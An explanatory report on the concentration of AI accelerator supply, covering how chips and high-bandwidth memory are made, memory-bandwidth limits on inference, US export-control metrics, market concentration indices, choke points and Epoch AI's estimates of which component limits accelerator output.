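# Concentration of AI hardware supply: memory shortages, accelerator choke points and the rise of domestic chips in China

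## How an AI accelerator is made and who makes it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H200, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend are accelerators. The largest AI developers use hundreds of thousands of them. A developer's compute, the amount of calculation available to it, largely determines how big a model it can train and how many people it can serve.

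No company makes an accelerator on its own. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. It buys the main parts from a handful of manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which depend on machines from a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. When one of the manufacturers cannot keep up with orders, as the memory makers currently cannot, AI developers everywhere get fewer accelerators or pay more for them. The United States uses its authority over several firms in this supply chain to keep advanced accelerators and their parts from China, and Chinese companies are moving their spending to domestic chips, meaning accelerators that Chinese companies design.

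### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B300 accelerator, also sold as Blackwell Ultra, has two pieces of silicon that do the calculating, called logic dies, and eight stacks of memory, side by side in one package.

Nvidia's engineers, most of them in the United States, first describe the circuits in software. Specialised programs turn that description into a layout of transistors and wires and check it for errors. The main makers of these programs are the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, which is owned by Germany's Siemens.

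Nvidia then sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry for the B300 is TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, and etches away or deposits material where the pattern allows. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the equipment for the other steps.

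A printing machine can expose only a limited area of the wafer at a time, which limits the size of a die. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's chips had grown close to this limit. With its Blackwell generation, Nvidia switched to two dies per accelerator. Nvidia says each of the B300's two dies is as large as the machine allows. Together they hold 208 billion transistors, and a link between them carries 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as one chip.

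SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own plants and deliver it as finished stacks. For the B300, TSMC also joins the logic and memory, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only very fine wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the logic dies and the memory, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

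Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta, build packaged B300s into servers. Nvidia's largest standard unit for this chip is the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 B300s and 36 of Nvidia's general-purpose Grace processors. The B300s in each rack contain a total of 144 logic dies and 576 HBM stacks. They draw up to 1,400 watts each, or about 100 kilowatts per rack, so a building full of racks needs its own substation and cooling plant. It also needs a network to connect the racks.

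The company that owns a data centre is often not the one that trains models there. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their accelerators from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Renting also lets customers use accelerators remotely, without owning or importing them.

Google, Amazon and AMD design their own accelerators and have them made in much the same way, with TSMC handling logic and packaging and the same three firms supplying memory. Huawei's Ascend chips also combine logic dies with HBM, but Huawei has to find other suppliers for part of the work.

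### The construction of high-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, but its makers assemble it differently and it sits in a different place. In a normal computer, the DRAM chips are a few centimetres from the processor, and data reaches them across the circuit board through a narrow channel, which has 64 data lines for a standard memory module.

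Manufacturers make an HBM stack by piling up several DRAM dies and connecting them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. Another die at the bottom stores no data and handles the traffic between the stack and the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary on US export policy, credits AMD with the key idea and SK Hynix with the first working HBM chip, in 2013. AMD put HBM into a video-game graphics card in 2015, and Nvidia announced its first data-centre chip with HBM a year later.

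Because the stack sits immediately beside the logic die, the wires between them are short, and the interposer has room for thousands. The B300 has 8,192 data lines to memory, or 1,024 for each of its eight stacks. Its total memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second, is 8 terabytes. That works out at roughly 8 gigabits a second per line, which is not far from what a line of ordinary modern DRAM carries, so nearly all of the gain comes from the number of lines. (A correction at the foot of Nvidia's page gives twelve stacks instead of eight, but 8,192 does not divide by twelve.)

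Each stack in the B300 has twelve DRAM dies and holds 36 gigabytes, for 288 gigabytes in all. One accelerator therefore uses 96 DRAM dies, all of which must work and connect properly with their neighbours. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) points out that stacks with more dies are harder to manufacture and package. Some of the machinery is the same as for logic chips, since ASML's equipment also prints DRAM.

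### Why a fast processor idles

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the accelerator must read the weights from memory and multiply them by numbers that represent the text so far. The weights are kept off the logic die because it has room for only a tiny fraction of a large model.

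The size of a model in bytes, divided by memory bandwidth, therefore gives the least time in which an accelerator can read the weights once. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a paper on sending weights through optical fibre, uses the example of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. That makes 140 gigabytes. On a B300 the sum is:

140 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 0.0175 seconds

A single user can therefore get at most about 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 140 billion operations altogether. The B300 can do around 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so it needs less than 0.06 milliseconds for the arithmetic but 17.5 milliseconds to fetch the data, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

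Real systems are slower than the calculation suggests. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings for four Nvidia chips running models of 7 to 8 billion weights for one user at a time. The L4, a small chip with slow memory, reached about 81 per cent of its peak bandwidth. The H100, which has eleven times the bandwidth, reached 27 per cent. At least for small models and single users, other delays matter more once memory is fast enough, so extra bandwidth raises speed less than proportionally.

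Operators can recover much of the idle time by serving many users together, because the accelerator then reads the weights only once for the whole batch. But it also stores a record of each user's text, the key-value cache, and has to read each record separately. Bandwidth still limits this part of the work, whatever the batch size, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. The records also take up memory. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 670 gigabytes of weights, and *BOOST* (2026) puts its key-value cache at one gigabyte for each user with a text of about 32,000 tokens. Three B300s could hold the weights with 194 gigabytes to spare, enough for fewer than 200 such users. An accelerator gets both its memory capacity and its bandwidth from its HBM.

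All this applies to writing an answer, but inference (running a trained model) begins with a different step, in which the accelerator processes the user's whole prompt at once. In that step it can use each weight for many tokens before fetching the next, so arithmetic becomes the limit. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the accelerator moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation when writing the answer as when reading the prompt.

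Training looks more like the reading of a prompt. The model processes thousands of tokens together, so the accelerator does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, says that processing speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. But training also needs plenty of memory capacity, because the system has to store the corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, also needs as much bandwidth as other inference, because the model generates a lot of text.

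Chip designers have known about the mismatch for decades, and it has kept growing since William Wulf and Sally McKee named it the "memory wall" in 1994. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Arithmetic speed therefore rose about fivefold in the time bandwidth took to double.

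### Measures of compute, and what an export control is

Developers and data centres own or rent many kinds of accelerator, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their compute. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. A B300 is about 2.5, and a rack of 72 B300s is about 180.

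Governments need a measure for a different purpose. An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people abroad. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for accelerators. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and what for, as BIS explains in its guidance. For accelerators the main technical characteristic is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

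TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which chip makers count as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters leave out the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros.

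The table applies both measures to three Nvidia chips. The specifications come from Nvidia, and the stack counts for the H100 and H200 come from IFP. The last two rows are calculated from rounded figures.

| | H100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| HBM stacks | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
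| 8-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| TPP | about 16,000 | about 16,000 | about 60,000 |

The B300 has two and a half times the H100's capacity in H100-equivalents but nearly four times its TPP, because only the B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which it does at three times its 8-bit speed. The more developers use 4-bit arithmetic, the more closely the TPP ratio reflects the difference between the chips in practice. At the end of 2025, IFP judged that most training did not yet use it.

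A larger gap in both measures, H100-equivalents and TPP, is that neither counts memory. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it scores the same on both, but it has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth and can generate answers correspondingly faster wherever bandwidth is the limit. In a January 2026 rule, BIS (2026) set a limit on total DRAM bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

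## Concentration and choke points

Three companies supply HBM, and only one supplies extreme-ultraviolet machines. Economists compare such markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of ten equal-sized firms scores 1,000. In 2023, US competition authorities lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

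### The index for high-bandwidth memory

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 57 per cent of HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 22 per cent and Micron 21 per cent. The index is therefore:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

The index squares each firm's revenue share, which gives large firms extra weight, so SK Hynix accounts for 78 per cent of the index with 57 per cent of the revenue. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4.

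By the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had fallen to 50 per cent, while Samsung had 33 per cent and Micron 18, which gives an index of about 3,900 (the rounded shares add up to 101). Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that SK Hynix had technical trouble with HBM4, the newest generation, and that customers approved its stacks later than planned. Samsung had been shipping HBM4 since February. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from regional export statistics that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. A change of leader barely moves the index, because it cannot fall below 3,333 in a market with three suppliers.

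The index also depends on how broadly the market is defined. Counterpoint Research's market-share figures for all DRAM in the same quarter give an index of about 2,750. The same three firms lead, but the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has 10 per cent, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. The narrower HBM market is the right one for accelerators, because replacing HBM with ordinary memory modules would sacrifice most of the bandwidth.

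### Shares at each step

*Artificial Intelligence* applies this index to the whole supply chain, using data as of July 2026. Most of its chip figures come from market researchers such as TrendForce, Counterpoint Research and Synergy Research Group, and a few come from a 2021 study by Saif Khan and colleagues at Georgetown University. The table below replaces its HBM and accelerator figures with newer or better ones.

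| Step | Leading share | Index | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | three firms, 63% | 1,410 | Synergy Research Group, 2025 |
| Chip design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 | TrendForce, 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, 50% | about 3,900 | Counterpoint Research, second quarter of 2026 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, just over 60% of computing capacity | about 4,200 | Epoch AI, share from January 2026, index for the third quarter of 2024 |
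| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | TrendForce, 2025 |
| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan, 92% | no figure by firm | Khan and colleagues, 2021 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | sole maker |

The packaging index is TSMC's share squared, because the study leaves small unnamed suppliers out of the sum. The true value could be at most 100 points higher. The figure for leading-edge logic is less reliable, because it is a country's share rather than a company's, and the study labels it as 2025 but cites a source from 2021. Taiwan's position has probably not changed much, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* still gives TSMC the vast majority of the world's capacity in the processes labelled 3 and 5 nanometres, two of the most advanced.

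For some steps, the study gives only the combined share of several firms. For example, five firms make 90 per cent of silicon wafers. If they were equal in size, the index would be about 1,600, but if one had 70 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it would be 5,000.

*Artificial Intelligence* gives the leading firm an 86 per cent share of accelerators, based on analysts' estimates. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) put Nvidia's share at about 90 per cent in August. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gave it about three-fifths of AI computing power. Much of this gap probably comes from the different units of measurement.

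Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2024 imply that Nvidia supplied 61 per cent of the computing capacity shipped by the five largest designers, measured in H100-equivalents, but about 80 per cent by cost. An H100 cost around $25,000. Google's TPU v6e had 93 per cent of the H100's capacity on paper but cost Google only around $4,000, because Google pays suppliers to make the chip but does not pay another company a profit on the finished accelerator. The concentration index for that quarter is about 4,200 by capacity and 6,500 by cost. Cost is the better measure for judging who earns the profits in this market, and capacity for judging who could supply compute if Nvidia did not. Epoch AI is least sure of its figures for Amazon, and it had no price for Amazon's older chips.

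Google's chips have since become a much larger business. Broadcom, the American company that supplies most of them, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia has grown too. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described the company's dominance as spreading from training into inference. On these rough figures, Nvidia's share of computing capacity stayed near 60 per cent through 2026.

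### Firms, countries and buyers

South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, had 79 per cent of HBM revenue at the end of 2025, and the United States, home to Micron, had 21 per cent. The concentration index calculated by country instead of by firm was 6,682, and it rose to about 7,200 two quarters later. Concentration by firm fell over the same period because Samsung took share from SK Hynix, but Samsung also took share from Micron, which raised South Korea's total.

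The number of competing suppliers matters to a company negotiating over price, but a government that fears a cut-off cares how many other governments could order one. For that purpose, Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, hardly count as separate sources. The gap between concentration by producer and by country is even larger for AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates a concentration index of around 500 for the organisations that develop frontier models, but more than 5,000 for their home countries, since nearly all the organisations are American or Chinese.

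Buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, thanks to its TPUs. Further up the supply chain, four American designers buy most of the HBM and CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia is the largest source of demand for HBM, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026).

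Large buyers limit what a large supplier can do. Kwon describes how the memory makers' prospects for HBM4 sales changed when Nvidia adjusted the production schedule of Rubin, its first accelerator with HBM4. A memory maker that refused to supply Nvidia would lose its biggest customer to its two competitors. Nvidia is similarly exposed to its own buyers. TechRadar's *This is probably the most important graph of 2025 so far* (2025) pointed to its dependence on three customers.

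### What makes a step a choke point

A step in a supply chain is a choke point when three conditions hold: whoever controls it is able and willing to refuse supply, those cut off have no adequate substitute, and building a replacement would take them longer than they can wait.

The index describes only how suppliers divide a market today, so it contains none of this information. A firm may lead simply because it makes the best product. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, let alone of the power to cut off someone's supply.

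Controlling a price and controlling supply are also different things. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's unit cost, then for small changes:

percentage rise in unit cost ≈ θ × percentage rise in the input's price

Gallium, a metal required for some chips, makes up a negligible part of a finished chip's cost. If it accounted for one-thousandth of the cost and its price tripled, the chip would cost 0.2 per cent more. The greater threat is an interruption in supply, because manufacturers cannot make these chips without gallium.

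China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which gives the market an index of 9,804, almost as high as that for extreme-ultraviolet machines. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. But gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina without recovering the gallium in it. To recover it, they would need to add equipment to existing plants, which is much easier than inventing a new kind of machine. According to one assessment that the study cites, existing alumina and zinc production could supply five times the current output of gallium. Replacing a supplier can therefore take many years longer in one market than in another with nearly the same index.

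The controller's willingness to stop supply is the hardest condition to judge from market data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could halt production of new accelerators worldwide under an international agreement, because there are only a handful of logic plants, packaging plants, HBM producers and suppliers of extreme-ultraviolet machines. It assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. Companies that earn most of their revenue from a product will not normally stop selling it unless a government forces them to.

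### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known account of how governments use such positions comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who named the practice "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. In their view, global networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub gains power over everyone who depends on it. The state can cut an adversary off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, and collect information on what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

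One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. It is based in Belgium, and in 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made it disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman stress that a state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can direct the companies running it. For accelerators, the United States has such an agency in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose licensing system also requires exporters to tell the government who is buying what.

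The main objection to using a choke point is that doing so weakens the government's position. It gives the target, and other countries that fear the same treatment, a reason to pay for alternatives that previously made no commercial sense. The minerals data in *Artificial Intelligence* give this objection some support. For every mineral with reported reserves, mining is more concentrated than ownership of the ore, and where refining data are also available, refining is more concentrated still. Most of that concentration comes from where companies and governments chose to build mines and refineries, so others can build capacity elsewhere.

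They often fail to, and the same study explains why. A new refinery needs assured raw materials and customers, and an established producer can sell below cost until the newcomer leaves the market. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. An export ban removes this obstacle by taking the foreign product off the target country's market, so customers there can buy only from local producers. A government that bans exports can therefore expect to keep its leverage only as long as the input is technically hard to make, and China is now testing how long that is by spending on domestic chips.

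### Four cases

ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines meet all three conditions most clearly. Chip makers can partly replace them with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades on the technology before chip makers used it for volume production, around 2019. The Dutch government controls exports of the machines, and ASML has never shipped one to China. Blocking sales works slowly, because it limits the chips a country can make in future years but does not affect the accelerators it already has. Similarly, a foundry that already owns the machines would not have to stop production immediately if ASML refused to sell it more.

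TSMC's packaging has a high concentration index, but whether it is a choke point depends on who is being denied access. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Nvidia and the other American designers have no alternative of comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). A war or earthquake in Taiwan would be a disaster for these companies. But TSMC has strong reason to keep serving its best customers, so nobody is currently using this vulnerability as leverage.

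TSMC's packaging is a weaker choke point against China than the figure of 8,100 suggests. US rules have barred TSMC from working for Huawei since 2020, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced more than 100,000 Ascend accelerators a quarter in early 2024, each combining logic and HBM in one package. Epoch AI warns that its ranges for Huawei are loose. Chinese packaging firms evidently offer a substitute, though it may be slower and more wasteful.

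High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has roughly half the concentration index of packaging but gives more leverage over China. Designers can switch between the three makers, as Samsung's recent gains show, so no single maker controls a choke point. The three would control one if they acted together, and a government that can restrict all three also controls one, as the United States does through its export controls. Every new accelerator needs several more stacks of HBM, so a cut-off takes effect as soon as stockpiles run out, whereas a lithography machine that is already installed can keep making chips.

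A target of export controls can build up large stocks if it has warning. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of HBM supply that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four American designers rose to about 38 per cent. This fits reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of US controls, although the figure may also include unused capacity and errors in the estimate. Once stocks run out, how long the choke point lasts depends largely on CXMT, which already makes DRAM dies in volume but does not yet appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM figures.

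Nvidia shows most clearly why a high concentration index does not prove leverage. Measured by computing capacity, accelerators score about 4,200, almost the same as HBM did at the end of 2025. Nvidia does have market power. Huxiu reports that its profit margin is 75 per cent, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. But an American developer that Nvidia turned away could go to Google, Amazon or AMD. Broadcom's chief executive told analysts in September 2026 that the company had delivered TPUs in high volume to Anthropic as well as Google, and that custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were on the way, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and other smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Nvidia's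 chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November.

Switching from Nvidia would still take time, because its rivals depend on the same suppliers and Nvidia has secured much of TSMC's advanced capacity. Customers cannot switch to a good alternative chip this year if no manufacturer has the capacity to make more of them.

A Chinese developer has fewer options, because US export controls also cover the other American chip designers. The US government's leverage over Chinese developers comes from its authority over all these designers and their suppliers. Nvidia's market share adds little to that leverage, and Nvidia would rather sell to China. When it cannot, its Chinese customers turn to domestic chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped below 60 per cent as Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to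 less than 60 percent*.

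## Which component limits the number of accelerators

An accelerator needs logic, HBM and packaging together, and a designer that runs out of one cannot make up for it with more of the others. The bottleneck is the input whose supply currently sets the limit on total output. To find it, work out how many accelerators each input would allow if the others were unlimited, and take the smallest number:

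accelerators = min(logic supply ÷ logic per chip, HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip, packaging supply ÷ packaging per chip)

### A worked example

When memory is the limit, the number of accelerators can fall while their total computing capacity rises. For example, 288 million gigabytes of HBM is enough for 2.04 million H200s at 141 gigabytes each, or 1 million B300s at 288 gigabytes each. Switching production from the H200 to the B300 would roughly halve the number of accelerators but raise their total computing capacity from 2.04 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

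Suppose there is enough logic for 1.5 million B300s and enough packaging for 1.2 million (both figures are invented). The table shows what happens when one supply grows.

| | Logic allows | HBM allows | Packaging allows | B300s made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
| 25% more packaging | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
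| 10% more HBM | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 50% more HBM | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

The extra packaging lines stand idle because there is no memory to put through them. Extra HBM raises output until packaging becomes the bottleneck at 1.2 million accelerators, and any HBM beyond that only adds to stocks.

The rule is exact for one chip design in one period. In practice, designers keep inventories of parts and each has its own supply contracts, so Google can be short of one part while Nvidia is short of another. Accelerator designers can also outbid buyers outside AI for some inputs.

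### How Epoch AI estimated supply and demand

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated how much of the world's supply of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. No company publishes these numbers.

Epoch AI estimated demand for components from chip sales. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so it estimated how many of each chip were sold by assuming a mix of products and dividing revenue by estimated prices. It then multiplied these numbers by the components each chip requires and allowed for failures. When packaging fails, the manufacturer also loses the logic die and the memory. If 95 per cent of packages work, making one working B300, which contains 288 gigabytes of HBM, uses about 303 gigabytes.

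Manufacturers use the components weeks before the chip is sold. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC finishes the logic wafers about ten weeks before the sale and starts packaging them with the HBM about eight weeks before. It therefore assigned about 77 per cent of the logic and two-thirds of the HBM and packaging in each quarter's chips to the previous quarter.

Sales figures also leave out chips in stock. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory valued at $21.4 billion, at cost. Epoch AI attributed 70 to 80 per cent of it to accelerators and assumed that 70 per cent of the unfinished ones had reached packaging. It added 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip for China that Nvidia could not sell there after new US restrictions in April 2025. It also counted about 700,000 H200s that Reuters had reported in Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025.

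Epoch AI used a different method for the supply of each component:

- For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers by estimated prices, around $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, and scaled up the result on the assumption that TSMC has about 90 per cent of world capacity.
- For packaging, it took analysts' figures for TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between.
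- For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and divided them among the quarters using the memory makers' revenue and market shares.

Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times to see how much the uncertain inputs mattered, drawing prices, yields and other assumptions at random from plausible ranges. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and its 90 per cent interval is the range that holds the middle 90 per cent of the results. A useful check is to count the runs in which the four designers appear to use more of a component than existed, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, this happened in about 5 per cent of runs for HBM and almost none for packaging.

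Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. Epoch AI warns particularly about those for packaging in the first quarter of 2025 and HBM in the fourth, when the estimated shortages peaked. The neighbouring quarters point the same way, so the direction is more believable than the exact peaks.

Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia are close to those of other analysts. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, compared with JP Morgan's estimate of 192,000, and puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69 per cent, compared with TrendForce's 68. The estimates for Google differ more. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 81,000 packaging wafers in 2025, compared with JP Morgan's 96,000, although the bank's figure may include chips that Broadcom supplies to other customers. The main weakness of Epoch AI's estimates is that they depend heavily on assumptions about product mix, yields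 and stocks, which the companies do not disclose. Epoch AI also has no data on Google's and Amazon's component stocks, so it probably understates their use.

### Why two figures for packaging differ

Epoch AI has also published a simpler annual estimate, in which the four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The introduction to its quarterly data puts their share at 80 to 85 per cent.

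The lower figure covers the period after the shortage eased. In the quarterly data, the four designers used 99 per cent of capacity in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 per cent in the next three quarters. The capacity-weighted average for the year is 87 per cent.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how each method handles the eight-week delay. The quarterly method assigns demand to when TSMC packaged the chips. The annual method compares 2025 chips with the capacity of a year that began about eight weeks earlier. TSMC was expanding quickly, so that earlier year had capacity for fewer wafers.

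| | Annual estimate | Quarterly estimate, 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS supply | 580,000–625,000 wafers | about 645,000 wafers |
| Four designers' share | over 90% | 87% |
| Advanced logic supply | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 3.8 million wafers |
| Four designers' share | about 12% | about 10% |
| HBM supply | $31.6 billion | about $35 billion |
| Four designers' share | over 90% | about 90% |

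The 645,000 figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's 377,000 wafers were 58.5 per cent of the total. If the four designers' consumption stays the same, the smaller supply raises their share from 87 per cent to between 90 and 97 per cent. But the consumption estimates also differ. For example, the annual method assumes that only half of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. The 87 per cent figure is the better one for the calendar year.

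The logic figures differ for the same reason, since the annual method uses a 16-week delay for logic. AI designers took only 10 or 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic in 2025, depending on the method, but most of its HBM and packaging.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98 and then 99 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 within a year, and the designers' share fell. Stocks of chips packaged with the older version, CoWoS-S, built up in mid-2025, but CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, remained in short supply.

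By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM was 64 to 68 per cent during 2024, then rose to 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 97 per cent in the fourth. Nvidia was moving to chips with much more memory, and US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024.

That rise does not by itself prove a shortage. Epoch AI measures packaging supply by capacity but HBM supply by sales, so idle lines lower the designers' share of packaging but not of HBM. If Chinese customers stopped buying, the American share of HBM would rise even if the memory makers had plenty left to sell. Better evidence is that all three memory makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI cites reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

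The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $19 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component cost grew from 52 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for these two estimates are 48 to 56 per cent and 60 to 67 per cent, which do not overlap. The ranges would overlap only if the errors in all four cost categories were large and pushed the share in the same direction.

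A component's share of cost does not show whether it limits the number of accelerators. Logic dies made up only 13 per cent of component cost at the end of 2025, but no accelerator works without them. Cost shares are more useful for estimating the effect of price changes. A 10 per cent rise in the price of HBM would add about 6 per cent to the component cost of an average accelerator.

### Why 3-nanometre logic became scarce

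Until 2025, accelerator designers who needed more logic could outbid the makers of phones and computers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers together. TSMC made most accelerators on its older 5-nanometre family of processes, including the one used for the B300.

The main accelerator families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, are all moving to 3-nanometre processes in 2026. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output this year and 86 per cent in 2027. The 60 per cent includes networking chips and the general-purpose processors in AI servers, whereas Epoch AI's figure of 10 to 12 per cent counts only accelerators and covers the 3- and 5-nanometre processes together, so the two are not directly comparable.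 Even so, once few phone wafers are left, accelerator designers can no longer get more capacity by outbidding phone makers.

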